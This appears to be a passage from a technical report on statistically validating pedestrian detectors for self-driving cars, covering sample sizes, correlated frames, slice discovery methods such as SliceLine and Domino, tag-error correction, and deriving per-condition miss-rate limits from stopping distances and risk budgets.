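Here C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i encounters out of n. 95% confidence means that if testers repeated the whole procedure many times, the bound would be at or above the true miss rate at least 95% of the time. This is different from a 95% probability that this particular model's true miss rate is below the bound.

If the detector never fails, only the first term remains, and the formula becomes (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or

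n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

To support a miss rate under 1% with 95% confidence, testers need 299 samples without a failure. To support 0.1%, they need 2,995. Statisticians call the approximation for small rates the rule of three: the number of samples needed is close to 3/p, where p is the miss rate. Topan and colleagues apply the rule to driving time, calculating that a manufacturer needs about 60,000 hours without a failure to show at most one failure in 20,000 hours with the same confidence. Pai's limit of 2 in 10,000 would take about 15,000 approaches without a failure.

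The same formula gives the bound for a sample that testers already have:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Even if the detector had found everyone in the two night frames that RISC identified, two failure-free samples would have supported only the claim that the failure rate is under 78%.

Testers who expect a few misses need a larger sample. The table lists the smallest sample that supports each limit at 95% confidence.

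| Miss rate to support | No misses | 1 miss | 2 misses | 3 misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 | 76 |
| under 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 | 153 |
| under 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 773 |
| under 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 | 7,752 |

The smallest sample is often a poor choice because a good detector can easily fail the test. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of processing 299 samples without a miss. With about 1,940 samples and up to 12 misses allowed, its chance of passing rises to about 80%. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) calculates this chance, called the power of the test, when choosing sample sizes.

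The same paper combines a bound on the perception failure rate with a bound on how often the car meets an obstacle. Either bound can be wrong, so the two must share the 5% risk of error. If each has 97.5% confidence, both hold together at least 95% of the time. The number of failure-free samples needed to support a 1% bound on the miss rate then grows from 299 to 368.

### Three misses in 67 frames

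A common shortcut replaces the exact bound with a formula based on the normal distribution:

upper limit = m + z · √(m(1 − m)/n)

Here m is the measured miss rate, and z depends on the confidence level. If the detector misses nobody, m is zero and so is the upper limit, however small the sample. The shortcut can also give an upper limit that is too low when there are only a few misses.

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, use this formula in a safety case for a lidar detector. They took KITTI frames with another car ahead and separated out crowded scenes, defined as those with more than ten objects within 40 metres. The table compares their upper limits, taken from 99% intervals, with the exact limits for the same data.

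| Slice | Frames | Measured miss rate | Shortcut limit | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scenes | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 6.9% |
| Crowded scenes | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 15.4% |

The detector did slightly better in crowded scenes, but the upper limit on its miss rate there is much higher because 67 frames, with three misses, are too few to estimate the true rate precisely.

The effect is far larger for a whole approach. In this safety case, the car loses track of a stopped vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more frames without braking can lead to a crash. Salay and colleagues therefore treat 14 or more misses in an approach of up to 55 frames as hazardous. If misses are independent, their per-frame limits allow this in about 1 in 87,000 ordinary approaches and 1 in 490 crowded ones. With the exact limit, the rate for crowded approaches rises to 1 in 27.

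Crowded scenes make up about 4% of the data but account for almost 90% of the calculated risk. This is mostly due to the shortage of crowded frames, since the detector did no worse on them. The developers could probably reduce the calculated risk more cheaply by collecting more crowded scenes than by improving the detector.

Some methods require more images than necessary. Pai sizes a test set with Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any distribution of errors. The inequality requires 26,393 independent images to keep the measured miss rate within 1.2 percentage points of the true rate, with at most a 0.1% chance of a larger error. Pai calls this a pessimistic worst case. If the true miss rate is near 10%, the normal approximation gives about 6,800 images, and it is accurate enough for planning because hundreds of misses are expected.

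### When 3,000 frames are worth 194

Rare conditions make even modest samples expensive. If a slice contains 0.2% of all frames, a random sample needs

299 / 0.002 ≈ 150,000 frames

to include 299 from the slice on average. For a 95% chance of getting at least 299, it needs about 164,000.

A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 150,000 frames in 83 minutes, but a single drive of that length would not be enough. Consecutive frames show almost the same scene, so if the detector misses a pedestrian in one, it will often miss them in the next. Survey statisticians measure the resulting loss of information with the design effect:

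design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · r

In this formula, m is the number of frames in each sequence, and r is the correlation between misses in the same sequence. If r is 0, every frame adds as much information as an independent sample. If r is 1, the detector misses either all the frames in a sequence or none, so one frame per sequence is enough.

With 30 frames per sequence and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5. A set of 3,000 frames then carries about as much information as

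3,000 / 15.5 ≈ 194 independent frames

If the detector misses nobody in these 3,000 frames, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 1.5%. Wrongly treating the frames as independent would give 0.1%. Using the effective sample size of 194 in the binomial formula is an approximation, but a much better one than using 3,000.

The 3,000 frames come from 100 sequences and are equivalent to about 194 independent frames. A higher frame rate would hardly help, because ten times as many frames from the same sequences would be equivalent to about 199. Recording another 100 sequences would double the 194.

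The correlation is hard to know in advance and can't be estimated from a test with no misses. A cautious solution is to count each sequence as one sample. A hundred sequences without a miss then support the claim that fewer than 3% of sequences contain one. If the sequences are equally long, the miss rate per frame is also below 3%, because it can't exceed the share of sequences with a miss.

The correlation also differs between slices. Salay and colleagues expect errors caused by rain or snow to be independent from frame to frame, but those caused by a car's reflective surface to recur throughout the approach. They also expect a detector that misses an unusual-looking car once to keep missing it. A correlation estimated in rain could therefore be far too low for a slice defined by clothing or appearance.

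When a slice contains some misses, testers can estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole recorded scenes. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) does this for 6,019 nuScenes frames from 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each. The procedure draws 150 scenes at random, allowing repeats, keeps all the evaluated frames from each, and recalculates the result. It repeats this 2,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. If r, the correlation between frames in the same scene, were 0.5, the 6,019 frames would carry as much information as about 290 independent ones. Resampling is less reliable for small slices, and if no recorded scene contains a miss, every repetition gives a miss rate of zero.

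Separate sequences can be related too. A hundred encounters recorded on one wet evening share the same rain, streets and camera, so testers can learn little from them about other wet evenings. If those shared conditions strongly affect the miss rate, testers need to count evenings or drives as the independent units.

### Testing 20 slices at once

Testers who check several slices have to consider how the risks of error add up. Suppose they check 20 slices and accept a 5% risk, for each slice that exceeds its limit, of passing it anyway. Whether they need a stricter test depends on what they want to claim.

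The claim that every slice meets its limit needs no correction for testing 20 slices. Testers accept the claim only if all 20 slices pass. If the claim is false, at least one slice exceeds its limit, and that slice passes at most 5% of the time. Testers therefore wrongly accept the claim at most 5% of the time.

A good detector will often fail at least one slice by chance when many are tested. If it has a 95% chance of passing each of 20 independent slices, its chance of passing them all is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Using the smallest possible sample for each slice, which allows no misses, makes a chance failure much more likely. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.1% in every slice, a tenth of the 1% limit, has only about a 1 in 400 chance of getting through 299 samples in each of 20 slices without a miss. Testing 913 samples per slice and allowing up to four misses gives the same protection against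 accepting a bad slice, and this detector then passes all 20 slices about 95% of the time.

Testers need a correction for multiple tests if they keep the slices that pass and drop the others from the ODD. If all 20 slices exceeded their limits, there could be a 64% chance that at least one passes by luck and stays in the ODD. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% risk by the number of slices, which leaves 0.25% for each. A failure-free test for a 1% limit then needs 597 samples per slice instead of 299.

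A search for slices with unusually high miss rates needs a correction for a similar reason. Suppose the detector misses 5% of pedestrians overall, and each of the 20 slices contains 200 pedestrians. Testers would then expect ten misses in a typical slice.

| | No correction | Bonferroni correction |
|---|---|---|
| Misses needed to flag a slice | 16 | 21 |
| Chance of at least one false alarm if all slices are typical | 60% | 2% |
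| Chance of flagging a slice with a true miss rate of 10% | 86% | 44% |

The correction removes most false alarms, but it also makes testers overlook a slice with twice the usual miss rate more than half the time. For finding dangerous conditions, it is usually better to accept some false alarms and then test the flagged slices on new data, because the measured miss rates of slices found by a search tend to be higher than their true rates.

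### Making small samples go further

Stratified sampling, pooling and simulation can reduce the amount of new data testers need, but each adds an assumption that could be wrong.

In stratified sampling, testers choose how many samples to draw from each slice. If 150,000 recorded frames include about 300 in thick fog, a visibility sensor can tag those 300, and labellers can ignore the rest. This reduces the labelling, but testers still have to drive enough to record the foggy frames. The method assumes that the tags are right and that testers draw at random within each slice. If the sensor misses patches of fog further down the road, the result describes only fog around the car.

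Pooling combines results from related slices. If Salay and colleagues had pooled their crowded and ordinary scenes, the shortcut formula would have given an upper limit of about 6.6% for both, instead of 11.0% for crowds. But they separated crowded scenes because they expected more misses there, and 67 frames are too few to rule that out.

Partial pooling moves each slice's estimate part of the way towards the average of similar slices. Suppose testers give the related slices the same weight as 100 samples with five misses, and a new slice has 20 samples and no misses. The new slice's data alone put the upper limit on its miss rate at 14%. Including the related slices lowers that limit to about 7.5%.

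If the detector instead misses six of the 20, the pooled estimate is (5 + 6) / (100 + 20), or 9%, although the slice's own miss rate is 30%. Partial pooling works well when the slices are similar, but it can hide the unusual slice that testers most need to find. They should therefore report the unpooled result too, and choose the weight of the related slices before seeing the new data.

Simulation can also add information, even if the simulator gets the miss rate wrong. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, run the same encounters in reality and in simulation, then simulate many more. They use the extra simulations to judge whether the real sample was unusually easy or hard:

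estimate = real result − β · (simulated result on the same encounters − simulated result on the extra encounters)

The factor β depends mainly on how closely the real and simulated results agree on individual encounters. Suppose a detector misses 10 of 100 real pedestrians. In simulated versions of the same encounters, it misses those 10 and five others, but in 1,000 extra simulations it misses only 10%. The real sample was therefore probably harder than average. The best value of β is about 0.61, which lowers the estimated miss rate from 10% to about 7%.

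With n real encounters, k extra simulations and a correlation of ρ between the paired results, the variance of the estimate falls to this share of its original value:

1 − ρ² · k / (k + n)

In the example, ρ is 0.79, and the variance falls by 57%. The 100 real encounters are then worth about 234.

Luo and colleagues report a larger gain when estimating a car's average distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections. With 138 paired runs and 781 extra simulations, they matched the precision of 807 real runs. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.995. A correlation that high is much easier to reach for a distance than for rare misses, because the simulator has to fail on the same few encounters as the real system.

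The gain almost disappears when the correlation is low. In a test of how well a four-legged robot followed speed commands, the correlation was 0.07, and the variance fell by less than 1%. The researchers then used 50 of their 200 paired runs to learn a better mapping from simulated to real results. They say that matching the improvement without simulation would have taken 38% more real tests, but their reported variances imply only about 6% more. They appear to have left those 50 runs out of the 38% figure.

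This method uses a correlation across encounters for a single system. A benchmark that ranks many detectors similarly on artificial and real images, as in the comparison of synthetic corruptions described earlier, doesn't measure that correlation.

Luo and colleagues also assume that both the real and simulated encounters follow the distribution of the intended use, but they acknowledge that real test data often contain too many interesting or critical scenarios. In the invented example, if the extra simulations all came from well-lit streets, the adjustment from 10% to 7% could be due only to the easier lighting.

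The method also cannot replace the exact bound when a slice has no real misses, so testers still have to apply that bound to the real encounters alone. The real results in such a slice are all identical, so their correlation with the simulated results is undefined and β is zero. The estimated miss rate and its calculated variance are also zero, even if the slice contains only two real encounters.

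## Finding weak slices that nobody listed

The sample sizes and bounds described so far apply to slices that are already defined. A detector can also be weak in an unlisted condition, and testers who measure only the listed slices will miss it. Slice discovery methods are algorithms that search test results for these unlisted weak slices.

### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

An early example is *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019), which examined a model that looks for 14 conditions in chest X-rays, including pneumothorax (collapsed lung). The model was scored by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that it ranks a random image with the condition above a random one without it. For pneumothorax the AUC was 0.87, close to the published result.

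A radiologist then looked through the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. After the radiologist labelled the drains, the AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without one. The model did worst on untreated patients, whose lives are in danger. This was not visible in the overall score because 80% of the test images with a collapsed lung showed a drain.

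Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification, which means that a labelled class contains distinct subsets that no label records. More detailed labels can help find them. On hip X-rays, such labels showed that a model with 98.1% recall overall found only 90.0% of subtle fractures. But somebody has to think of a subset before labelling it, and new treatments can make any list of subsets out of date. A new type of scooter or reflective jacket could do the same for the crossing car. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) adds that clinically relevant failures do not always match the patient data that developers have.

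### Searching over tags

One family of methods searches through combinations of tags. SliceLine, which Sagadeeva and Boehm published in 2021, examines every single tag, then every pair, then larger combinations, and ranks them by a score:

score = α · (eₛ − e) / e − (1 − α) · (n − nₛ) / nₛ

Here eₛ is the error rate on the slice, e is the error rate on the whole test set, and nₛ and n are the numbers of samples in each. The first term rewards a high error rate and the second penalises a small slice. The setting α, usually 0.95, determines the balance. Suppose a detector misses 5% of the 10,000 pedestrians in a test set:

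| Slice | Pedestrians | Miss rate | Score, α = 0.95 | Score, α = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 15% | 1.45 | 1.89 |
| B | 200 | 30% | 2.30 | 4.46 |
| C | 100 | 30% | −0.20 | 3.96 |

The whole test set always scores zero. With the usual setting, slice C scores below zero and so ranks below the whole test set, even though the detector's miss rate there is six times the average. A slice with 1% of the pedestrians needs a miss rate above 31% to score above zero.

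The penalty protects against flukes in tiny slices. But a condition can be rare in the test set and still be common on the road, or rare in both and very dangerous. Testers should run the search with several values of α and look at the small slices separately.

SliceLine can only combine existing tags. It can find that a detector is weak on partly hidden pedestrians in dark clothes only if somebody has tagged both occlusion and clothing.

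### Clustering similar images

The second family of methods needs no tags. Before producing its output, a neural network turns each image into a long list of numbers called an embedding, and images that it processes similarly have similar embeddings. Clustering methods look for groups of images with similar embeddings where the model makes many errors. *The Spotlight* (2021) uses the embeddings of the model under test. *Domino* (2022) uses embeddings from CLIP, a separate network that places images and text in the same space, so Domino can also suggest a description of each group.

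Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried simple clustering on their X-rays. For pneumothorax, only 17% of images in the high-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. A reviewer comparing the two could have spotted the drains. On X-rays of bones and joints, the model was weak on degenerative joint disease, with an AUC of 0.76 against 0.91 overall. But the disease appeared in 12% of images in one cluster and 8% in the other, a difference that a reviewer could easily overlook.

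Clustering can only separate images by features that the embedding records. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that networks learn during training to ignore irrelevant variation, so clusters may miss problems in the image signal itself. Camera noise could lower a detector's recall but barely change its embeddings. For such faults, testers would do better to measure noise, brightness and sharpness directly and use the measurements as tags.

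Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) tested these methods in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*. They trained models on deliberately wrong labels to give them known weaknesses, then counted how many each method found.

| Method | Found in images of simple shapes | Found in photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
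| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |

PlaneSpot, the researchers' own method, compresses the embeddings to two dimensions before clustering them. Even PlaneSpot found fewer than half of the weaknesses in photographs, although the researchers accepted looser matches there than for the simple shapes. Weaknesses were generally harder to find when a model had several of them or when they were narrowly defined, and a real pedestrian detector probably has many narrow ones. Natural weaknesses may be easier or harder to find than those caused by wrong labels.

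A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a detector has no hidden weakness. *The Spotlight* states that its method can show that a systematic error exists but cannot prove that a model has none.

### Correcting for wrong tags

Searching over tags gives clearer results than clustering because every slice comes with a description, but the description is only as good as the tags. Gannamaneni and colleagues, whose results on hats and pedestrians appeared earlier, designed their method around this problem:

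1. Engineers list attributes from the ODD, such as age or clothing colour. CLIP compares each image, or a cut-out of each pedestrian, with a text description of every option and assigns the closest one.
2. A person checks 60 random images for each tag and estimates what share of the tags are right.
3. A formula uses these shares to correct the error rates.
4. SliceLine searches single tags and pairs of tags, once with the observed error rates and once with the corrected ones. The method then merges the two lists.

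To see how the correction works, let a be the true error rate on the slice and b the true error rate on everything else. P is the share of samples tagged as inside the slice that really belong there, and Q is the share tagged as outside that really are outside. Wrong tags mix the two groups:

observed error inside = P·a + (1 − P)·b

observed error outside = (1 − Q)·a + Q·b

Solving these equations for a gives the correction:

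a = [Q · observed inside − (1 − P) · observed outside] / (P + Q − 1)

Suppose 70% of the tags inside the slice and 95% of those outside are right, and the observed error rates are 0.20 and 0.05. The true error rate on the slice is then

(0.95 × 0.20 − 0.30 × 0.05) / 0.65 ≈ 0.27

The observed rate was too low because easier samples had entered the slice under wrong tags.

The result is less precise than it looks. If a person finds 42 correct tags among 60, the true share of correct tags could plausibly be from 58% to 80%, so the corrected error rate could be from 0.32 to 0.24.

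The uncertainty grows as P + Q approaches 1, where the tag carries no information. Gannamaneni and colleagues therefore discard slices when P + Q − 1 is close to zero. For the "not blurry" tag on BDD100K, P + Q − 1 was only 0.19, so changing the observed rate inside the slice by one percentage point changes the corrected rate by almost four. On a railway dataset, the method gives an error rate of exactly 100% for young pedestrians with dark skin. The reported difference from the average implies that the formula gave about 110%, which is impossible, and that the software capped it.

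The correction also assumes that tagging mistakes and detection mistakes are independent. Both inside and outside the slice, the detector must fail equally often on pedestrians CLIP tagged correctly and on those it tagged wrongly. This is doubtful, because darkness and occlusion can confuse both CLIP and the detector. Gannamaneni and colleagues derive extra terms for this dependence but leave them out of the search, since estimating them would take a lot of manual checking. Their experiments show that the assumption does not always hold.

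The method covers only missed objects, because describing whatever caused a ghost detection would require tags for almost everything else on the street.

### Checking the method on celebrity photographs

The CelebA photographs come with labels for 40 attributes, so the researchers could compare their corrected rates with true ones. They used nine of the attributes and took the 60-image checks from the existing labels instead of asking people. All seven of the worst slices that the method found involved hats, including these four:

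| Slice | Observed error | Corrected error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hat, female | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Hat, young | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Hat, no beard | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Hat, not smiling | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

The observed rate was too low for all seven slices. The corrected rate was closer to the truth for five of them, equally far away for "hat, no beard" and further away for "hat, not smiling". The corrected rate was too high for every slice except "hat, female", possibly because the model under test also fails on objects that CLIP mistakes for hats. For example, if CLIP tagged headscarves as hats and the model often failed on both, the formula would wrongly count the errors on headscarves as errors on hats.

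Gannamaneni and colleagues argue that overestimating an error is safer than underestimating it. That is reasonable when deciding which slices to investigate, and the correction worked well here, since the seven slices included the six that were truly the worst. Without the correction, the top slice was "hat, pale skin", although CLIP is poor at recognising pale skin. But a requirement must be based on a measured miss rate, and an error of 18 percentage points is too large for that.

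The researchers also ran three clustering methods on the same photographs. They compared the top slice from each method with the five truly worst slices by dividing the number of images in both slices by the number in at least one, which is the same ratio as IoU.

| Method | Images in top slice | Error rate | Share of all errors | Highest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 11,726 | 62% | 64% | 0.24 |
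| Spotlight | 4,050 | 92% | 33% | 0.32 |
| SVM-FD | 2,642 | 43% | 24% | 0.16 |

Domino's top slice contains almost two thirds of all errors, and its suggested descriptions include "vocalist" and "choreographer", so a developer would not know what data to collect. SVM-FD's description does mention a hat. Gannamaneni and colleagues conclude that their own slices are easier to act on, which seems right for attributes on the list.

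The overlap figures are weaker evidence. The reference slices use the same nine attributes as the researchers' method, so a clustering method that found a real weakness outside those attributes would score badly. The researchers also give no overlap for their own method. CLIP tagged 7,393 photographs as women in hats, but only 2,947 show a woman in a hat, so the overlap for that slice is at most 0.40.

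### Letting a language model propose the tags

A tag search is limited by the attributes that engineers think of. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) uses GPT to propose attributes instead. It shows GPT pairs of images and asks how they differ, then asks which features are likely to cause errors in the task. The resulting attributes describe the main object, the background and the image as a whole. GPT then tags every image, and an algorithm searches the combinations of tags. The algorithm skips any combination with fewer than ten samples, along with every longer combination that contains it, because adding a tag can't make a slice larger. For combinations of four attributes, the search was about 510 times faster than checking every combination.

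Chen and colleagues tested four detectors on cars and pedestrians from KITTI. They counted a slice as weak if its average IoU was at least 0.2 below the detector's overall average, and found between 2,014 and 4,808 weak slices for each detector. No team could investigate that many, and chance probably accounts for some of them. Suppose a detector misses 10% of pedestrians in every condition, and testers flag any slice of ten pedestrians with at least three misses. About 7% of slices would meet that rule by chance, or 1,400 out of 20,000.

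The worst tenth of the slices overlapped by 86% on average across the four detectors. Chen and colleagues attribute this to difficulties inherent in the task. But all four ran on the same images with the same tags, so a few difficult images could make the same small slices look bad for all of them.

A repair experiment provides better evidence that the slices are useful. The researchers trained a detector further on 500 extra images from its weakest slices, and its mAP on separate test images rose from 0.651 to 0.683. With 500 random images instead, the mAP rose only to 0.655.

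Chen and colleagues think wrong tags are unlikely to matter much, because a few misplaced samples hardly change a slice's average. This holds if only a few tags are wrong. On CelebA, however, CLIP's wrong tags lowered the observed error rate for women in hats from 0.69 to 0.38. GPT may tag more accurately than CLIP, but testers should still check some of its tags by hand.

*GH-ESD* (2025) describes a search for weak slices that works on individual objects within an image, which suits detectors better than tagging whole images. The method generates hypotheses about where a detector fails and tests them statistically. The paper also introduces a benchmark of real detector failures that experts have annotated, so researchers no longer have to rely on artificially induced weaknesses.

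*CB-SLICE* (2026) uses an additional model that predicts named concepts before giving its answer. The method separates slices where this model gets a concept wrong from slices where the concepts are right but their combination is rare. For example, a pedestrian detector might mistake an umbrella for part of a car, or it might recognise the umbrella but have seen few people with umbrellas at night. The first problem may need better labels or a different model, while the second calls for more examples of the combination.

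### Whether people can interpret a discovered slice

A cluster of images is useful only if somebody can say what the images have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether 15 computer science students could do this. Each student looked at 12 groups of images, some from Domino or PlaneSpot and some made up of random errors, and wrote down a hypothesis about where the model failed. The researchers counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on images that matched it was at least 20 percentage points below average.

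| Source of the images | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Domino also did better than PlaneSpot, although PlaneSpot had done better in the photograph tests by Plumb and colleagues. The study was too small to establish which of the two is better for people.

Slices that looked convincing were no more reliable than the others. When a description fitted at least 15 of the 20 images shown, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all hypotheses from the two algorithms. Three students saw each slice, and all three gave the same explanation for only a quarter of the slices from the two algorithms.

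These success rates may be too high for rare driving conditions. The researchers could test only 136 of the 180 hypotheses, because they found too few matching images for the rest. They also took the matching images from the test set the algorithms had already searched, so some may have been the same images that suggested the hypothesis. Testers should ask several people to describe a slice and treat each description as a guess until it has been tested.

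### Confirming a slice on fresh data

The worst slice from a search usually looks worse than it is, partly because clustering methods tend to select images the model gets wrong. In an example from Plumb and colleagues, a model is right on 90% of images of zebras with people. If a method returns only the other 10%, a user could conclude that the model fails on all images of zebras with people.

Selection has a similar effect even when tags define the slices. Suppose a detector's true miss rate is 10% in each of 100 slices, and every slice contains 50 pedestrians. By chance, the worst slice will have about 11 misses on average, or 22%. If testers measured that slice again on new pedestrians, its miss rate would fall to around 10%.

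Before collecting new data, testers should write down the rule that defines the slice and the result that would confirm the weakness. For example, they could decide that 16 or more misses in 100 new encounters that fit the rule will confirm it. A slice with the ordinary miss rate of 10% reaches 16 misses only about 4% of the time, while a slice with a true rate of 22% does so more than 90% of the time. This test needs no correction for the 100 slices in the original search, because it checks a single slice chosen in advance.

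The new encounters should come from different drives, and a person should check their tags. If the original tagger selects the new sample, it can repeat its errors and include pedestrians who don't belong in the slice. Checked tags also remove the need for the correction formula. If new recordings are too expensive, testers can set aside some drives before the search begins and use only those for confirmation.

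### When a tag is not the cause

A confirmed slice shows where a detector fails but not why, because its tag can be confounded with another condition, as night was with city B in the earlier example. Suppose the detector misses many people in dark coats. People wear dark coats mostly in winter, when test cars make more of their recordings at dusk, so the dim light could be the real cause. Testers could check by putting a dark coat and then a light one on the same dummy.

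Medical researchers face the same difficulty. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* examines a model that detects abnormalities in mammograms. Architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue, raised the risk of a missed abnormality even after the researchers allowed for breast density, race and age. Density and race were not significantly associated with misses. If the researchers had compared one subgroup at a time, they might have blamed the wrong factor.

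### Adding the slice to the list

A confirmed slice has to pass the same checks as any other candidate. "A pedestrian whose umbrella hides their head and shoulders" could pass, but "Cluster 17" would fail because its members change whenever developers retrain the network that produces the embeddings.

If the condition lies within the ODD, engineers add the rule to the list and collect data for it. In ISO 21448 terms, an unknown condition has become a known one. If nobody can describe what the images have in common, testers can keep them as an open finding but cannot yet write a requirement for them.

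The slice should stay on the list after developers fix the weakness. Plumb and colleagues cite research in which fixing one weakness often made others worse, so after each fix testers need to remeasure every listed slice and search again for new ones.

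## Setting the performance each slice needs

Suppose a detector misses 3% of pedestrians by day and 12% on unlit roads at night, and the testers have enough data to trust both figures. These results don't show whether 12% is acceptable. That miss rate might be harmless in a vehicle that moves around a depot at walking pace, but lethal on a country road. Engineers have to set the required level separately, and can derive it from the vehicle's stopping distance, a limit on total risk, what people can see, or a regulation.

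### How far ahead the detector must see

A car travelling at speed v, with a delay t before the brakes act and a deceleration a, needs this distance to stop:

d = v·t + v² / (2a)

At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, a vehicle travels about 7 metres during a half-second delay. The rest of the stopping distance depends on the road surface. The table assumes decelerations of 8, 5 and 2 m/s², round numbers chosen to illustrate dry, wet and snowy roads.

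| Speed | Dry road | Wet road | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 9 m | 11 m | 22 m |
| 50 km/h | 19 m | 26 m | 55 m |
| 70 km/h | 33 m | 48 m | 104 m |

Bad weather therefore makes the detector's task harder and the images worse. At 50 km/h on snow, the detector has to find a pedestrian at 55 metres instead of 19, and the greater distance makes the person appear about a third as tall in the image. If fog also limits daytime visibility to 100 metres, 57% of the light from a pedestrian reaches the camera from 19 metres away, but only 19% does from 55 metres.

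If an engineer requires the same detection distance in every slice, the requirement will be too easy in bad weather. The stop-sign tests by Vassilev and colleagues had this flaw in the rain. The 50-metre requirement for the crossing car would be too short on snow, where stopping from 60 km/h takes about 78 metres with the same half-second delay.

The distance also affects which people the detector has to find. At 50 km/h, the car covers 19 metres in 1.4 seconds and 55 metres in 4 seconds. A pedestrian walking towards the car's path at 1.4 metres per second is about 2 metres from it in the first case and 5.6 metres in the second, probably still on the pavement. A requirement that covers only people on the crossing or within one metre of it would often be too narrow on snow. The car would also have to predict who is about to step out.

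The delay deserves as much scrutiny as the braking, because part of it comes from perception. A car moving at 50 km/h travels another 2.3 metres if it waits for five frames, at 30 frames a second, before acting on a detection. A rule that tolerates single-frame misses has to include that distance.

Detecting a pedestrian slightly late is still much better than detecting them at the last moment. On the wet road, the car needs 26 metres to stop from 50 km/h. It hits the pedestrian at about 28 km/h if it first detects them at 20 metres, and at about 38 km/h if it first detects them at 15 metres. Engineers can therefore set one limit on misses at 26 metres and a much stricter one at 15.

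Braking distances determine where and by when the car must detect the pedestrian. The limit on how often the detector may fail, whether one approach in a hundred or one in a million, depends instead on how much risk is acceptable.

### Sharing out a total

A manufacturer can set the rates by starting with a limit for all driving and dividing it between the conditions. Suppose the detector may miss at most 1% of the pedestrians it encounters, and the manufacturer knows the exposure to three conditions. The manufacturer could give each condition its own allowance or apply the 1% limit to every condition separately. The table compares these options for a detector that performs exactly at its limits.

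| Condition | Exposure | Limit from shared total | Misses per million encounters | Limit in every slice | Misses per million encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 80% | 0.5% | 4,000 | 1% | 8,000 |
| Rain by day | 15% | 2% | 3,000 | 1% | 1,500 |
| Unlit night | 5% | 6% | 3,000 | 1% | 500 |
| All | 100% | 1% | 10,000 | 1% | 10,000 |

The two policies allow the same number of misses but distribute the risk differently among pedestrians. Under the shared total, a pedestrian on an unlit road is 12 times as likely to be missed as one on a dry day. Under the uniform limit, everyone faces the same miss rate, but the detector may miss twice as many people on dry days as under the shared total.

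A strong argument for the shared total is that it directs effort to where it prevents the most misses. Suppose that, for the same cost, developers could lower the miss rate from 0.5% to 0.4% in daytime or from 6% to 5% on unlit roads. The daytime improvement would prevent 800 misses per million encounters, and the improvement on unlit roads would prevent 500. A manufacturer that cares only about the total should choose the daytime improvement, even though people on unlit roads are at far greater risk.

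Those people could reasonably object. Many of them may have to walk there because they work night shifts or live on roads without pavements or lamps. They also gain nothing from a detector that is safer in daylight unless they go out then. No measurement can settle whether a smaller total justifies leaving them with a higher risk. That is a value judgement, and a manufacturer should state it openly instead of leaving it implicit in a table of limits.

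The manufacturer could combine the rules by keeping the 1% total and allowing no condition to exceed 3%. It would have to halve the limit on unlit roads, but could raise the limit on dry days to about 0.69%. This would shift 1,500 allowed misses per million encounters from unlit roads to dry days. The 3% maximum is also a judgement, but it prevents the worst outcomes for a small group without requiring equal performance everywhere.

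Fixed limits for each slice also have the practical advantage of not depending on exposure figures. If unlit roads turn out to account for 10% of encounters instead of 5%, and dry days for correspondingly fewer, the limits in the shared budget allow a total miss rate of about 1.3%. A detector that misses at most 1% in every condition misses at most 1% overall, whatever the mix of conditions.

### Counting deaths instead of misses

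Both policies treat all misses as equally harmful, but some misses do more harm than others. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reports in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) that 77% of pedestrian deaths but only about half of pedestrian injuries occur in the dark, so there are about 3.3 times as many deaths per injury in the dark as in the light. Darkness here includes lit streets, and higher speeds on dark roads may explain part of the difference.

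If a miss on an unlit road is three times as likely to kill as a miss by day, it counts three times as much toward the budget, which raises the weighted total in the example from 1% to 1.6%. To bring the total back to 1% without changing the other limits, the manufacturer has to lower the limit for unlit roads from 6% to 2%. Weighting misses by severity can therefore remove much of the gap between the shared total and the uniform limit, without any appeal to fairness.

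The total itself also has to come from somewhere. Engineers can start from the fatality targets that Topan and colleagues describe, but going from deaths per hour to a miss rate takes several assumptions. Suppose the manufacturer allows one death from missed pedestrians in 100 million hours. The car meets one pedestrian an hour whom it would hit if it did not brake, and one in ten such collisions is fatal. The tolerable rate of missed encounters is then

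(1 / 100,000,000) / (1 × 0.1) = 1 in 10 million

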